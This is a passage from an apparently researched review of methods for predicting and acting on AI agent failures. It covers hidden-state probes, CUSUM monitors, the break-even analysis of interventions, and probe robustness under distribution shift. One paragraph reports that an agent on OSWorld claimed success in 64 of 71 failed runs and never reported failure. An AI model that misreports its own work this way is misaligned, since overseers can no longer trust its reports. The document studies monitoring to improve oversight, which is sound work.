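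*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks. An agent solved the first in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. A predictor could ignore the runs and give every attempt its task's failure rate, 10% or 90%. There are 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. In 81 of them, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It gives both runs the same score in the 18 pairs from the same task, and it ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. Its AUROC is 0.90 across both tasks but 0.50 within each.

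In large benchmarks, almost every pair of runs involves different tasks or different models. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore also computed AUROC using only pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, much like the paired puzzle answers in the looped-model study. The first three rows below come from about 80,000 coding runs.

| Predictor | All pairs | Same model and task |
|---|---|---|
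| Failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns of the run | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Hidden-state probes, two other models | – | 0.51 |

In the hidden-state test, two open models each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times, and probes used the hidden state after one to ten turns to predict failure. For one model, the data were precise enough to make a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or higher unlikely. A baseline using only the length of the run so far beat the best probe when AUROC was computed over all pairs of runs, including runs of different tasks, but it was also at chance when comparing runs of the same task.

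Failures were harder to predict in stronger agents. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason for caution in applying results from small agents to stronger ones.

These findings conflict with how Ruan and colleagues interpret their probes. In a text-based crafting game, their probes predicted failure after the first round with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 on two small models. Stopping runs early, with a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, saved up to 60% of generated tokens. They held out whole tasks, so the probes couldn't memorise which test tasks were hard, but they could still recognise hard tasks in general. The savings hold even if they come mostly from detecting task difficulty, but in that case a gate could save more by declining hard tasks before they start. Ruan and colleagues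 ran each task four or eight times, so their data would allow a test of whether the probes can tell failed runs from successful runs of the same task.

A detector's score can also reflect how long a run is. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 660 runs of customer-service agents, of which only 64 succeeded. Their detector measures how far each hidden state is from the average in successful runs and takes the maximum over the run. Its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting steps and 0.640 for transcript length. After they removed the part of the score that transcript length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.679, losing more than a third of its lead over chance. They didn't adjust for the number of steps, although it was the stronger baseline and a maximum tends to rise with more steps. Some of the remaining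 0.679 may still reflect length.

The AUROC was 0.624 on failures without any tool error. At a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, only 25% of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% would be correct if 1% failed.

Many of these failures involved no fatal mistake to detect. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished. An alarm halfway through such a run can at best predict that the agent will stop too early.

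Agents also change course, and low confidence in a search that the agent later abandons has little bearing on its final answer. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models research difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85. On one set of web-browsing questions, the agents explicitly changed direction in 87% of runs, and runs averaged 8.5 such changes.

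Early prediction worked better on command-line tasks, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, so early mistakes are harder to recover from than a fruitless search. They tested only outward signals. Probes might do better, but the within-task results for coding agents are not encouraging.

### Sequential alarms from outward behaviour

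CURA is a monitor that reads screenshots, actions, written reasoning and token counts, so it also works on models whose hidden states are unavailable. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested the monitor on an agent that fully solved 290 of 361 OSWorld tasks. In 64 of the 71 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming it had completed the task. It never used its command for reporting failure in about 9,100 calls. Its claims of success were right 88% of the time when it finished within ten steps, but 41% of the time when it took more than 50.

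At each step, the monitor adds up six standardised signals to get S. They include how many tokens the agent uses, how unexpected the next screen is, and how often the agent writes phrases such as "different approach". A running total W then accumulates the evidence:

new W = max(0, old W + S − 0.5)

This method, CUSUM, dates from 1954. An ordinary step lowers the total, W, or leaves it at zero, while a series of unusual steps raises it. If S is 2.5 at every step, W rises by 2 each time and crosses the threshold of 16.97 on the ninth step.

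Kumar and colleagues set the threshold with Learn-then-Test, using only successful runs and counting a run as an error if it ever triggers an alarm. This gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate per run is within the budget, so the threshold needs no correction for the number of steps.

| False-alarm budget | Observed false alarms | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
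| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. With a 10% budget, the monitor missed more than half of them, including every failure on media-player and document tasks. It did best on tasks involving several applications, where it caught 61%. The failures it missed were typically short and showed little repetition.

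Length again explains much of the signal. With a 10% budget, an alarm that fires after a fixed number of steps caught 34% of failures, compared with 41% for CURA on held-out data. When Kumar and colleagues scored finished runs, total tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.802 and the combined score 0.828, a difference within noise. The evaluation also used only one run per task, so it can't distinguish a bad run from a hard task.

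*E-valuator* (2025) instead divides the likelihood of the scores so far in a failing run by their likelihood in a successful one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that if the alarm sounds when this ratio reaches 1/α, a successful run triggers it with probability at most α, however long the run lasts. For a 10% limit on false alarms, the scores must be ten times as likely in a failing run. The guarantee is exact only if the score distributions for both kinds of run are known, and in practice a builder has to estimate them. Kumar and colleagues tried a related test whose guarantee also holds for runs of any length. With a 10% limit, its false-alarm rate was 9.7%. It gave earlier warnings than CUSUM but caught fewer failures.

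A check at the end of the run could catch some of the short failures that these alarms miss. The agent's own claim that it has finished is of little use, because it makes that claim in nearly every run. Li and colleagues instead asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the final score separated good runs from bad ones fairly well even though the models were badly overconfident. They showed this on research questions, so the method would need testing on desktop tasks before being used there.

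## When acting on an alarm does more harm than good

Acting on a correct alarm can still make the result worse, because it may interrupt a run that would have succeeded. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made on desktop and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps, so a gate that intervened at every error would have interrupted them unnecessarily about half the time.

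### The break-even failure rate

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare runs of the same tasks with and without intervention. Let p be the share of runs that fail without it, r the share of those failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it breaks. Then

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

which is positive when

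p > d / (r + d)

An intervention that breaks successful runs at twice the rate it rescues failing ones helps only if the agent would fail more than two thirds of the time without it.

Vasudev and colleagues ran a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen-3-8B as the agent. The intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and broke about 56% of successful ones, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, which gives

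0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

or a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The intervention ruined more than half of the successful runs, but there were very few of them to ruin.

All three rates come from the same pilot runs, so this isn't really a forecast. The full evaluation on 202 tasks is a better test. The agent failed 94.2% of those tasks, so the pilot's r and d imply a gain of about 8 points. The actual gain was smaller, between 1.1 and 2.8 points depending on the type of intervention.

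### An accurate critic that lowered success

The alarms in these experiments came from a critic, a separate 0.6-billion-parameter language model that reads the agent's steps and predicts failure, not from a probe on the agent's hidden states. The critic's AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94.

When the critic's estimate of the chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again ("rollback") or kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure ("append"). Vasudev and colleagues tried both responses, with and without temperature scaling of the critic's scores, on three agents and three benchmarks. HotpotQA and GAIA consist of questions, many of which need research or tools. The table shows each agent's success rate without intervention and, in brackets, the range of changes in that rate across the four set-ups, in percentage points.

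| | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 57.0% (−7.3 to −2.3) | 70.3% (−3.6 to 0.0) | 64.0% (−29.3 to −25.5) |
| GAIA | 18.9% (−10.0 to −4.4) | 34.4% (−11.1 to −3.3) | 46.7% (−34.5 to −30.0) |
| ALFWorld | 5.8% (+1.1 to +2.8) | 14.7% (−1.3 to +1.1) | 16.1% (−0.8 to +0.5) |

Even the best set-up cost MiniMax 30 points on GAIA, while the largest gain anywhere was 2.8 points. A high failure rate wasn't enough by itself, since Qwen failed 81% of GAIA tasks and intervention still made it worse. (GAIA had only 30 tasks, so the smaller changes there are uncertain.)

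On HotpotQA, the agent would have finished every broken run correctly within two steps. In one run, the question was which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" is in "Scream 2". The agent had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic flagged it immediately. The agent then started searching, the critic flagged the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

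Preventing early interventions doesn't help on every task. Allowing them only after step 5 reduced Qwen's loss on HotpotQA from 6 points to 4, but the same rule eliminated the gain on ALFWorld.

Despite the critic's high AUROC, using it to time interventions worked little better than intervening at random. On HotpotQA, Qwen succeeded 51% of the time with the critic, 49% when the system intervened equally often at random steps, and 57% without intervention. This may be because the AUROC pooled steps from different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that a predictor can score that well just by separating hard tasks from easy ones. But even if rollback had affected only the runs that were going to fail, success on HotpotQA would have risen by just 4.0 to 7.7 points, so better prediction would have had limited value.

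Calibration mattered mainly because it changed the number of alarms. For GLM, the fitted temperature was 8.81, so the raw estimate had to exceed 97% before the scaled estimate reached 60%. Interventions fell from 2.5 to 0.7 per task. Scaling improved results in five of six comparisons on GAIA, where interventions did harm, and worsened them in five of six on ALFWorld, where interventions could help. The HotpotQA comparisons split evenly. Many of the differences were small, and raising the threshold would have reduced the alarms just as well.

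The break-even condition doesn't depend on what raises the alarm, so it applies to a probe too. A probe's alarms could also distract an agent that is doing well. But a probe would flag different runs, so r and d would have to be measured again. The review *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that results like these don't establish that accurate monitoring is harmful in general.

### The same alarms with different responses

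Both rates depend partly on the predictor and partly on the response:

r = share of failing runs flagged × share of those that the response rescues

d = share of successful runs flagged × share of those that the response breaks

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of restarting an agent after the same alarms, either from scratch or with the option of reusing its earlier code edits. The agent was a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fixing software bugs, and the monitor was also a small language model that reads text. Going by their percentages, 167 of 500 runs failed, and the monitor flagged 114 of those and 80 of the 333 successful runs.

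| | From scratch | Earlier edits available |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued | 23 of 167 (r = 13.8%) | 33 of 167 (r = 19.8%) |
| Successful runs broken | 22 of 333 (d = 6.6%) | 7 of 333 (d = 2.1%) |
| Break-even failure rate | 32% | 10% |
| Change in success rate | +0.2 points | +5.2 points |
| Extra tokens used | 18% | 44% |

The agent's failure rate was 33%, so the gains from restarting from scratch barely offset the losses. Keeping the edits helped mostly because it protected runs that the monitor had flagged by mistake.

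An agent that is corrected in the middle of a run still chooses its own next steps, so the result depends on how it responds to the correction. Wang and colleagues also tried having Claude Sonnet 4 give the agent feedback as it worked. This raised the success rate of a weaker 9-billion-parameter agent by 4.2 points but lowered that of the 27-billion-parameter agent by 3.2 points.

A full handoff replaces the agent, so r and d depend on whether the new agent can finish the task from the current state. LEASH, the desktop system described earlier, gained from handoffs because its stronger model could complete many tasks that the weaker one could not. But a stronger model can't recover a run if the first agent has already done irreversible damage.

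Abstaining turns no failures into successes, so r is zero and the break-even failure rate is 100%. It can never raise the success rate and is worthwhile only if it prevents harm or saves computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed coding runs with a fixed token budget to test when stopping runs early would free enough tokens to solve more tasks. For that, the predictor needed an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 on runs of the same task, far above the near-chance scores of early monitors.

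In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point, then compared continuing, handing off to an expert and quitting. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing off was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, so a failure score can't be used to distinguish these cases, however well calibrated it is.

The same kind of predictor did better when it was trained on how well the handoff turned out instead of on whether the agent failed. The average shortfall from the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09, where success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, before small penalties for steps and handoffs. As with review value, it is useful to predict how much the intervention would change the outcome.

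In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff, a controller trained on the results of interventions again did better than one that relied on predicted failure. The first handed off 35% of tasks and completed 45%, while the second handed off 48% and completed 37%. Handing off every task gave a completion rate of 40%. The gains were much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was only a second attempt by the same model.

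### Restarting robots from the moment of the alarm

Simulated robots are useful for this kind of test because researchers can restore exactly the same state and try a different action. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,562 attempts by robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They then restarted from saved points 128,340 times, either letting the robot continue or running a fixed recovery manoeuvre first.

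On one test set with 66 failures, only 14 contained a point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. Adding the manoeuvre as a second option raised that number to 34. But on a deliberately weakened robot, 41 of 87 failures were recoverable with the manoeuvre, compared with 51 by continuing.

They also calculated whether it pays to stop the robot at an alarm and start over. They measured losses in resets and assumed that one reset is as bad as the time taken by ten typical successful attempts. On the same test set, one simple monitor caught 87.9% of failures, on average 87 steps before they would have timed out. Each catch saved time worth about 0.09 resets, while each false alarm added a loss of about 1.24. There were 0.159 failing attempts for every successful one, so the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor would break even was

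0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 = 1.0%

The actual rate was 7.25%. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could afford only about 3%.

Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 combinations of monitor and data set clearly beat never intervening. One monitor, which read the robot model's hidden states, ranked failures well, but a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate produced 26.5% on test data. In separate tests on weakened robots, which failed more often, this monitor beat never intervening in three of six cases. Responding to alarms with a recovery manoeuvre instead of a reset cut the monitors' excess losses by a factor of 3 to 13.

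All 262 failures in the data were timeouts, so the only possible benefit of stopping early was saving time. If a failing robot might break something, more false alarms would be acceptable.

Chen (2026), in *AEGIS*, reports a clear gain from a probe that reads a small robot model's hidden states. When the probe predicts failure, the system hands control to a model about nine times larger. To limit disruption, the system blocks handoffs during the first fifth of an attempt and caps the number of alarms per attempt. The probe's AUROC early in an attempt was only 0.76. Chen compared the timing of the probe's handoffs with two controls that gave the larger model a similar share of the work.

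| Timing of handoffs | Failures rescued, of 646 | Successes broken, of 54 | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handoffs | – | – | 7.7% |
| Matched schedule, ignoring the probe | 30 | 17 | 9.6% |
| Random steps | 33 | 10 | 11.0% |
| Probe | 65 | 10 | 15.6% |

This result fits the break-even condition. Here r is 10.1% and d is 18.5%, so handoffs help if the small model fails more than 65% of the time. It failed 92% of the time. If it had failed half the time, handoffs with the same r and d would have lowered success by about 4 points.

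The larger model succeeded 36.0% of the time when it handled every step, so the case for AEGIS is that it uses that model for only 38% of steps. Rolling the small model back and letting it try again gave a success rate of 20.5%, which is also higher than the rate with the probe's handoffs.

### Estimating the rates with a pilot

To estimate r and d, a builder can run the same tasks with and without the intervention and count the outcomes that change. On one set of 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen got 58 right without the intervention. The intervention rescued 7 of the 42 failures and turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures, so r was 17%, d was 19% and the break-even failure rate was 53%. Qwen failed only 42% of the time, so the intervention should stay off.

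Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks and a safety margin above the break-even rate. A pilot of that size would make a collapse like MiniMax's obvious but could not confirm a 3-point improvement. In the example, the change of −4 points has a 95% interval of roughly −12 to +4.

Chance also inflates the measured rates of rescued failures and broken successes, because an agent may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. If it succeeds half the time by luck, an intervention that does nothing will seem to rescue half the failures and break half the successes. Running the tasks twice without any intervention shows how often outcomes change by chance. Where the environment allows it, it is better to restore the state at the alarm and continue several times both with and without the intervention, as in RESCUE.

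The pilot tasks also have to resemble the real ones. In Chen's pilot, the probe's handoffs rescued 27 of 41 failures, or 66%, compared with 10% in the full experiment. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, since it would put the pilot's figure between about 50% and 78%. The small model succeeded far more often in the pilot (26.8% against 7.7%), so the pilot attempts were probably easier.

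If a pilot shows that interventions break too many runs, the system can wait until the agent has finished before acting. Li and colleagues recommend restarting research agents when their final confidence is low, partly because interrupting them earlier may stop them from switching to a better approach. The system can also run the agent twice and choose the better result. With a perfect judge, this would have raised success on HotpotQA by 6.7 to 11.0 points. For every agent, the gain would have been larger than with perfectly targeted rollback. But judging is difficult, and when Vasudev and colleagues used their critic to choose between a successful run and a failed one, it picked the successful run in only 9 of 19 cases.

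## How error predictors degrade on unfamiliar data

Developers fit a probe and its threshold on one set of questions, then use them on others. Users ask about new topics and word their questions differently, and the answers get longer or shorter. If the threshold is unchanged, three things can go wrong. The probe's score may rank answers less accurately. It may rank them as well as before but be too high or too low. The model may also make more errors.

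### What each failure does to a fixed threshold

The gate in the opening example withholds 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The table uses invented figures to show how it could perform on 1,000 new answers.

| | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Coverage | Delivered error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 140 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 78% | 7.7% |
| Ranking gets worse | 80 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 68% | 17.6% |
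| All scores drop, same order | 60 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 93% | 15.0% |
| More errors, same probe | 350 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 60% | 25.0% |

If the scores have only dropped, the builder can get back to a 7.7% error rate by moving the threshold, because the answers are still ranked correctly. If the ranking is worse, a stricter threshold can still lower the error rate, but it withholds more correct answers than before. If the model makes more errors, even a perfect gate would have to withhold 46% of answers to reach 7.7%.

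A higher base error rate also makes calibrated error probabilities too low. When the rate rises from 20% to 50%, the odds of an error rise from 1:4 to 1:1. If the probe's scores are still distributed as before among right answers and among wrong answers, the odds of an error quadruple at every score, and an answer with an estimated risk of 5% has a true risk of about 17%.

The models in *CorrectGuard* (2026) predict, without reading hidden states, whether a security filter has made the right decision. On 13 data sets left out of training, their AUROCs stayed high, but their probabilities drifted, and the lowest calibration error was 0.206.

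The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the base error rate. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), about 85% of a hidden-state score's alarms were correct, but three quarters of all the answers were wrong. If only a quarter had been wrong, 39% of its alarms would have been correct.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) measured a similar drop. Its probe uses one model's hidden states to check whether another model's answer is supported by the documents supplied with the question. The probe was scored by F1, which combines the share of unsupported answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With the threshold at 50%, F1 was 0.763 over six answering models, but about 0.40 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose answers were unsupported only about 10% of the time. The probe also ranked those two models' answers somewhat less well, so their low rate of unsupported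 answers doesn't explain the whole drop.

At the other extreme, almost none of a model's answers may be worth delivering. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested scores based on the outputs of a small model that picks out names in financial text. On familiar text, 34.3% of sentences contained an error, and answering only the 40% ranked most reliable cut this to below 2%. On the least familiar text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and none of the scores separated out a usefully large group of error-free sentences. Even a perfect gate would have had to withhold 94% of these sentences to keep the error rate among those delivered to 10%.

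Statistical guarantees also stop holding on unfamiliar data. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a conformal threshold for predicting robot failures met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new ones. Thresholds certified with Learn-then-Test met the target in 70% to 100% of experiments on new tasks, although their guarantee no longer applied there.

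### Five degrees of shift

Of the three failures, worse ranking is the hardest to repair. A change of style alone can cause it. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on textbook prose, and the probes' AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 on the reworded medical questions described earlier, with the largest drop on clinical notes.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test called ProbeDrift. The researchers trained over 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples, so only the kind of training data changed. They scored the probes on six data sets. Answers are about two words long in three of them (trivia, science questions and questions about a passage) and about 37 words long in the other three (medical research questions and two sets of news summaries).

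Their score, the prediction-rejection ratio, starts with all the answers and discards them one by one, from the most uncertain to the least. After each step it takes the average correctness of the answers that remain. If A is the mean of these averages, then

score = (A for the probe − A for random order) / (A for perfect order − A for random order)

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random ranking scores 0, and a ranking worse than random scores below 0. If 20% of answers are wrong, A is 0.80 for a random ranking and about 0.98 for a perfect one, so a probe with an A of 0.89 scores about 0.5.

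The table gives averages over the three short-answer sets for Llama 3.1 8B. The probes are small neural networks like those Azaria and Mitchell used. The examples in brackets are the training data used when the test set was trivia.

| Training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data set (trivia) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nine other data sets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
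| One other question set (medical questions) | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several sets from another task (news and chat summaries) | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One set from another task (chat summaries) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Sequence probability needs no training, so its score is the same in every row. The middle-layer probe beats it by 0.06 on familiar data and trails it by 0.11 to 0.31 everywhere else. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, sequence probability scored higher even on familiar data, at 0.64 against the probe's 0.58. Stacey and colleagues tested 11 probes and hybrids on both models, and only one ever beat sequence probability on short answers under a shift. That method scored 0.59 on Llama after training on nine other data sets, and −0.14 after training on one.

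The scores in the last three rows are too close to rank. Each comes from a single training run, and when Stacey and colleagues repeated one of these tests with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.10 on one data set and 0.05 for an average over three data sets.

Nearly every predictor failed on long answers. The middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on familiar data but only 0.03 to 0.12 when trained on any other data, and sequence probability scored −0.01.

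These results depend on the grader. Stacey and colleagues mostly graded answers with AlignScore, a small language model that rates how consistent an answer is with the reference answer. When GPT-5 graded the answers instead, the same probe scored 0.31 to 0.55 on shifted short answers and 0.08 to 0.14 on shifted long ones. They also trained probes on GPT-5's grades and tested them on the medical research questions, again with GPT-5 as the grader. These probes scored 0.69 on familiar data, 0.31 after training on nine other data sets and 0.46 after training on summaries.

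But the probe that had scored 0.69 scored −0.08 when AlignScore graded the answers. The two graders evidently grade long answers differently, perhaps partly because the model sometimes answered the medical questions with a bare yes or no, and AlignScore gave those answers low marks. Some of the apparent failure on long answers may therefore come from poor labels, though even with GPT-5's grades the probes lost a third to a half of their score.

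### Why the ranking breaks down

Stacey and colleagues found that probes failed on new data because the relation between the model's hidden states and its errors changed from one data set to another. The hidden states still contained information about errors, since linear probes worked when trained and tested on the same data set.

A linear projection was fitted on nine data sets to predict how correct an answer is. Its predictions had a correlation with correctness of 0.62 on those data sets, but −0.07 on another data set of medical research questions. When the projection was fitted on the medical questions instead, the correlation on held-out answers was 0.35.

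In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) computed a direction from true to false answers for each data set by subtracting the average hidden state of true answers from that of false ones. Scoring answers along this direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834 within a data set. Between data sets, the directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

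A cosine of 0.12 means that the old direction captures 12% of the gap between true and false answers in the new data. If hidden states varied equally in all directions, an AUROC of 0.834 would fall to about 0.55, but they don't, so this is a rough guide. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of error, such as missing knowledge and exaggerating a source, correspond to different directions.

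Their true and false answers were ready-made, and a probe trained on such answers can fail on answers the model writes itself. On one set of questions, a probe reached 0.943 on ready-made answers, but the direction learned from those answers scored 0.477, about chance, on the model's own. A builder should therefore train on the model's own answers, even if good collections of true and false statements are available.

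A probe may also have learned to detect something other than errors, such as the type of task. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined RAGTruth, a set of texts that models wrote from supplied material. In it, 86% of Llama 2 7B's descriptions of structured data contained unsupported claims, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every description of structured data and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. Azaria and Mitchell's probe reached 0.70, and the best specialised detector 0.75. A logistic regression on hidden states reached 0.80 but fell to 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

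*Grounding Probes* trained probes on the same data, RAGTruth, with better results. On a second benchmark, HaluEval, they had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogue, so having the same task in the training data didn't ensure good transfer.

### Code in new languages and on new benchmarks

Programs are convenient for studying shift because researchers can grade them with tests and set the same problem in several languages. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two open models write programs and then say in one word whether each program was correct. Averaged over correct and incorrect programs, these verdicts were right only 57% to 74% of the time. The team tried to predict both whether a verdict was right and whether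 the program would pass its tests.

One of their predictors is a probe on a "causal subspace", a small part of the hidden state that controls the model's verdict. To find it, they copy six coordinates of the hidden state from the model's reading of one program into its reading of another. An algorithm adjusts which six directions to copy until the second verdict changes to match the first. They then fit a logistic regression to those six coordinates alone. They hope that, unlike features that merely accompany errors, a part of the hidden state that determines the verdict will keep its meaning on new data.

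The table shows AUROCs for predicting whether the verdict is right. "New language" is the average for predictors trained on one of Python, C++ and Java and tested on another. "New benchmark" is for predictors trained on algorithm puzzles and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries.

| | Same language | New language | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Coder-30B** | | | |
| Probability of the verdict | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
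| Probe on the full hidden state | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Probe on the causal subspace | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | | | |
| Probability of the verdict | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Probe on the full hidden state | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Probe on the causal subspace | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With Qwen3-Coder, the subspace probe kept a 0.09 lead over the verdict's probability when the language changed, while the ordinary probe's lead nearly disappeared. Six random directions gave only 0.48 to 0.61, so using fewer numbers doesn't explain the improvement. With GPT-OSS, the subspace probe also beat the verdict's probability, which was close to guessing, but the ordinary probe did slightly better.

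How well a subspace controlled the verdict was also a poor indicator of how well it predicted errors. In some layers of GPT-OSS, copying the subspace's coordinates produced the intended verdict over 90% of the time, yet the subspace predicted errors no better than random directions.

Changing the benchmark degraded the predictors more than changing the language did. All the trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder scored below the verdict's probability when they were moved from puzzles to practical tasks. In the other direction, the subspace probe scored 0.70, slightly above the verdict's probability at 0.67.

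Predicting whether the program would pass its tests transferred better. An ordinary probe trained on puzzles reached 0.66 on Qwen3-Coder's practical tasks, close to the 0.69 of a probe trained on those tasks. This is because much of the prediction can be made from the problem alone. A probe given only the problem, before the model had written any code, reached 0.89 on familiar data, the same as one given the finished program. But it was near chance (0.51) at telling apart correct and incorrect programs for the same problem. When the language changed, no method exceeded 0.64 on that comparison for either model.

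These predictors mostly detect hard problems, much like the early-warning probes for coding agents. A gate can use their scores to select which problems need testing, but not to choose the best of several programs.

### Training a probe to ignore surface features

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They argue that ordinary labels let a probe exploit surface features, such as answer length, that may not predict errors on other data.

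To fix this, they add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether that word is accurate. The word is accurate if "True" follows a right answer or "False" follows a wrong one. With equal numbers of all four combinations of answer and word, neither the length of the answer nor the added word predicts the label by itself.

The error predictors were small neural networks trained on questions from TriviaQA and tested, without retraining, on questions from HaluEval and from PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The table gives their AUROCs.

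| | TriviaQA (familiar) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B** | | | |
| Ordinary labels | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Balanced labels | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | | | |
| Ordinary labels | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Balanced labels | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| **Qwen2.5 3B** | | | |
| Ordinary labels | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Balanced labels | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Probes trained on balanced labels did better than those trained on ordinary labels in five of the six tests on new data, even though they did worse on familiar data for two of the three models. This would be expected if ordinary labels lead probes to learn shortcuts. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, one the added word and the other the end of the answer, so the labels may not explain all of the difference.

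Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that the balancing also has a loophole, because a neural network can combine two features that are useless separately. If long answers are usually wrong, it can learn that "False" after a long answer and "True" after a short one are usually accurate, and so still rely on answer length. Linear probes can't combine features this way by themselves. The type of linear probe that did best on TriviaQA still reached 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA, which suggests that at least part of the signal is genuine.

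Some of the PopQA labels are doubtful too. Requests for clarification appeared in 21.7% of Llama's PopQA responses, often because a name was ambiguous, and these responses were all graded as wrong. Such requests were rare in TriviaQA.

Bhandari and colleagues left out the most important comparison, sequence probability, which beat almost every probe on shifted short answers in ProbeDrift. Their results show that a probe can carry over to new questions, at least in models of up to 3 billion parameters, but they don't show that it is the best score to use on those questions.

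### What makes a gate more robust

Some choices that hardly matter on familiar data matter a lot on unfamiliar data. Stacey and colleagues compared probes on three data sets, averaging the results over Llama and Gemma.

| Hidden states the probe reads | Trained on the same data set | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.09 |
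| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.52 | −0.05 |

*Grounding Probes* found that the best layers were just past the middle, and that averaging over the answer's tokens raised AUROC by 0.10 to 0.12 compared with reading a token near the end. Testing only on familiar data would show almost no benefit from averaging. In very long texts, averaging can dilute a brief signal, as it did in the Gemini probes.

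More elaborate probes did little to improve robustness. Linear probes were about as robust as neural networks when Stacey and colleagues trained them with gradient descent (0.26 on a different task), but much less robust when they solved for the weights directly (0.05).

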